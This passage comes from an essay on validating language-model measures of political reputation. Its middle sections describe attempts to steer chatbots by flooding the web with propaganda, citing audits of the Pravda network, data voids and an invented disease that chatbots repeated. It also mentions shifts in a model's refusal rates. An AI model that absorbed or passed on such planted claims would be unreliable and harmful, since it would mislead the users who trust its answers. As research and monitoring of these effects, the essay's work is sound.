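Sometimes a researcher has nothing to check a model's answers against. Ludwig and colleagues ask her to be honest about why. If she believes a careful reader could classify the texts but doesn't want to pay for one, she should pay to have a small sample classified. The problem is harder when she can't say what a correct answer would be, as may happen with "ideology" or "populism". Ludwig and colleagues object to defining the trait by whatever answers GPT-5 gives, because another model or prompt might reverse the finding. They suggest comparing the model's answers with those of experts and using the disagreements to work out what the concept means.

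A researcher can look for cases where public belief and fact conflict. Even without a full set of voting records, she might be able to find 20 pairs of politicians in which the one with the more conservative reputation has the less conservative record. She should choose the pairs before seeing the model's answers. If the model picks the politician with the more conservative record as the more conservative in 15 of the 20 pairs, it is probably tracking conduct, because a model that guessed would do this at least 15 times only about 2% of the time. If it picks the other politician in 15 pairs, its answers probably reflect reputation. Because these pairs are deliberately unusual, they show what the model tracks when reputation and record conflict, but not how accurate it is on ordinary cases.

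Later events can provide another check if reputation alone couldn't have caused them. A roll-call vote held after the training text ends, like the one on the 2022 gun-safety law, is a reasonable but imperfect test of a score meant to measure conduct. Layoffs ordered by people who dislike an agency's image are a poor test, because they would depend on its reputation whatever the agency did.

The event must also be hard to predict from older text. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT use web reports to rate how willing people in each US county are to borrow money, and its ratings closely matched credit scores published after the models' training text ended. But regional differences in debt and poverty are old, so a model could have partly predicted the scores from older writing about those places.

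Because results can change with the model, a researcher should run the final analysis on a saved copy of an open-weight model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, ask researchers to report at least the model, the date, how they accessed it, all its settings and the full text of the prompts. Other people can then repeat the measurement, though they will also repeat any errors in it. To guard against fishing for results, Asirvatham and colleagues have the researcher choose traits and definitions using a random half of the data, then report only what she finds in the other half.

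If these checks fail or aren't possible, the researcher should call the trait "perceived ideology" or "perceived competence", and say whose perception she means and as of what date. With the donor data, she could then conclude that senators whom people perceive as conservative raise more money, but not that voting conservatively brings in donations. She could also check the model's answers by asking the people whose perceptions matter. If they compared 200 randomly drawn pairs of senators, she could measure how far the model's comparisons differ from theirs, and correct the remaining pairs in the same way as the speeches.

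## How published text and model answers change each other

If language models mostly return published opinion, anyone can try to change their answers by publishing a lot of text. People who read the answers may change their own views, and some of what they write will enter the training text of later models. A researcher who measures reputations with a model therefore has to consider who has been writing about the subject, and whether earlier answers have influenced the people whose opinions she is studying.

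### Flooding the web

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through published text. Its roughly 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

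Most news reports quoted a figure from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the claim, 48% rebutted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

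Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and only four cited Pravda to support it.

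They attribute the citations to data voids, meaning topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic has to use whatever it finds. The citations depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
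| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Much of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from the questions and the scoring. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots answered as if it had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and added only a caution. By April, NewsGuard had also published rebuttals of several of the claims online in its report.

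The pattern in the table doesn't rule out flooding, however. Alyukov and colleagues wrote the narrow questions to match Pravda stories, so the questions with the thinnest coverage were also those on which Pravda supplied most of the text. Flooding that worked only where few other people write would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whatever the topic, and doesn't seem to target gaps in coverage. That is evidence about the network's intentions, but planted text could change a model's answers even if nobody aimed it at a gap.

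### What later audits found

Later audits found that chatbots cite sources openly attributed to the Russian state much more often than they cite Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links led to Pravda. The state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a pro-Russian view.

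The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covers the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election and collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for 1% of the citations to such sources. The rate didn't rise before the election, which suggests that the citations resulted from the assistants' ordinary way of choosing sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

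These citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so thin coverage can't be the main reason assistants cite state media. But the Latvian answers were generally factual, so thin coverage may still explain why assistants repeat falsehoods. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its 128 answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48% of those cases and Claude in 28%, or about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's.

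Coverage can also be thin because an event has only just been reported. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its author, Jessica Brandt, says it isn't clear that the Russia-linked group behind the video was trying to influence chatbots.

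Even a small amount of fabricated text can mislead chatbots. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* recounts how a researcher invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and several chatbots told users that it was real. Nobody else had written about the disease, so no other text could outweigh the invention.

### Measuring an obscure politician

Senators and state legislators differ greatly in how much planted text it would take to change their scores. Suppose 50 web pages compare two state legislators, A and B, and 30% of them call A the more conservative. Someone then publishes 200 pages that all say A is. The share rises to

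(0.3 × 50 + 200) / 250 = 0.86

If a model's answers matched those shares, A's score relative to B on a Bradley-Terry scale, which researchers build from pairwise answers, would rise from ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 to ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. For two famous senators with 100,000 such pages, adding the same 200 pages would raise the share from 30% to 30.1% and the score by less than 0.01.

Developers remove many near-copies of pages before training, so a real model's answers don't simply reflect page counts. Some developers also exclude particular sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded Pravda domains from its training text. They believe they were the first to filter propaganda this way. But NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and that its claims also appear on the sites it copies from. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia,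 LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links on Wikipedia, which developers are much less likely to exclude.

Filtering search results may not be enough either. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 and 13, but the sample was too small to show whether blocking helped.

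Flooding also exposes a weakness in using published opinion as a substitute for what people think. The Pravda network's millions of articles count as published opinion if we weight it by volume of text, but hardly anyone reads the network's sites. A model that absorbed those articles would report a reputation held by neither voters nor commentators.

A researcher scoring a little-known party or legislator should find out how many independent sources discuss it, and leave it out if only a few do. Turning off web search keeps out text published after the model's training, but not text planted before it. If she needs search, she should ask in more than one language and save the pages the model retrieved, not just the citations, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without citing anything. Repeating the question helps reveal thin evidence. When Mistral was asked eight times whether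 Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, some answers were yes, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and some stated that there was no evidence for it.

### Whether answers change what people think

Models can persuade people about politics, at least in experiments. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reviews several of these experiments. In one series, messages written by models were as persuasive as messages by ordinary people on policies such as taxation and paid parental leave. Another project tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues and found that answers with many factual claims were the most persuasive. Post-training and prompting made the models more persuasive but less accurate.

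Metaxa and Engler report the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't use their review to estimate how far a model might shift poll results. Asking a chatbot what a carbon tax is also differs from reading a persuasive message in a study. Other studies in the review are closer to everyday use. In one experiment, people who researched issues such as immigration with a model learned about as much as people who used Google Search, though separate research suggests that knowledge gained from a model's summaries may be shallower.

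Shifting opinion and narrowing it are different effects. Suppose a person's view on a scale from 0 to 100 is x, the model's answer conveys a position a, and the person moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

new view = (1 − w)x + wa

Suppose views average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and everyone moves a tenth of the way (w = 0.1) toward a model's position of 60. The average rises to 51 and the standard deviation falls to 18. A message that moved everyone up by one point would also raise the average to 51 but leave the standard deviation at 20. If an experiment reports only the average change, we can't tell which has happened.

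Only one study in the review bears on whether the range of opinion is narrowing, and it suggests that it isn't. Ideological divisions on Reddit's largest political forum grew after the release of ChatGPT, while toxicity and hostility between the two sides fell. One forum is weak evidence about the public, and its users were also reacting to many other events.

### Whether a few models centralise opinion

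Even a small effect on each person could matter because so many people use language models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In a March 2026 poll cited by Metaxa and Engler, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* argues that language models will make people's opinions more alike. Almost anyone can publish on social media, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Those companies hire from the same small group of researchers and train on much the same text, and according to the essay, their models' mistakes tend towards mainstream views. People also check fewer sources. In a Pew Research Center study from March 2025, Google users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the results.

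The essay concedes in a footnote that people can use the same model for opposite ends, since it will give the best case for either side of a question. It replies that the printing press also produced conflicting books while a few institutions controlled what it printed. That reply concerns who controls the models, but opinion narrows only if users receive similar answers. The audits give some reason to doubt this, since loaded questions brought up Russian state sources more than twice as often as neutral ones, and the Latvian results differed greatly between languages and between assistants. Chatbots that remember their users may make answers diverge further.

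If public opinion moves towards the models' answers, it will be harder to use polls to check them. In the example above, the model's position was 10 points from the public's average before people consulted it and 9 points afterwards. A researcher comparing the same saved model with both polls would think its answers had become more accurate, although only public opinion had changed. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that AI can "blur distinctions between measuring and manufacturing opinion", and that research relying on simulated answers could stop reflecting the people it claims to describe.

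### When later models learn from earlier ones

Answers can also affect later models directly, if developers train on text that contains them. Suppose a model's score for each legislator equals the legislator's true position plus an error, and that positions and errors each have a variance of 1. If a second model's errors had the same variance but were independent of the first's, the two sets of scores would correlate with each other at 0.50 and with the true positions at 0.71.

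Now suppose the second model has learned the published scores and averages them with its independent estimates to produce its own. The correlation between the two sets of scores rises to 0.87. A researcher who assumed the errors were independent would take the square root and conclude that each set correlates with the truth at about 0.93. The actual correlations with the truth are 0.71 for the first set and 0.82 for the second.

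Parts of this loop have already happened. Developers deliberately use one model to train another, as when the makers of talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, had Claude judge its replies. False text also gets into more respectable sources. A paper in the medical journal Cureus cited the invented reports on bixonimania as genuine, and the journal later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The citation alone doesn't show that a chatbot supplied the reference.

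The worry that published political scales have contaminated later models is reasonable but unproven. The study that scored senators with ChatGPT has been public since 2023, so later models may have learned from its results or from articles about them. Agreement between a new model and that scale wouldn't show whether this had happened, because ChatGPT and the new model could both have learned the senators' reputations from the same newspapers.

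A researcher could use the random differences between runs of a model to test whether later models copy published scores. She would publish the scores from one run and keep those from a second run private. If a later model agreed clearly better with the published run, it would probably have learned from the publication, since the two runs otherwise differ only by chance. The test requires scores that vary a fair amount between runs, and those on the senator scale do not. A simpler precaution is to check a new scale against a saved model whose training ended before anyone published the old scale.

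### Keeping a record of answers

These effects are hard to study afterwards, because nobody can find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if no one asked it then. Metaxa and Engler therefore propose continuous monitoring, in which researchers put the same questions to many models every day or week and store the replies. Their own system, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of topics weekly. It recorded that GPT-5 refused to answer questions about abortion more often while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and that refusals returned to their usual level a week later. Metaxa and Engler accept that the timing doesn't prove a connection.

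Cost is the most immediate obstacle to surveying models regularly. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, because the same model can answer differently each time. A weekly survey that asked five models about 300 topics, 20 times each, would collect 1.56 million answers a year in a single language. Even then, a refusal rate of 50% on one prompt would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so researchers would need to pool related prompts to detect anything but large changes. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to make such research cheaper and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits.

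A long record of a model's answers would help researchers tell whether they changed before or after the polls and the press did. It would be less useful for learning what users see, because a monitoring account has none of the personal history that chatbots increasingly draw on, and its operators choose the questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. With both the record and the usage data, researchers could estimate how many people had received a given answer before a poll.
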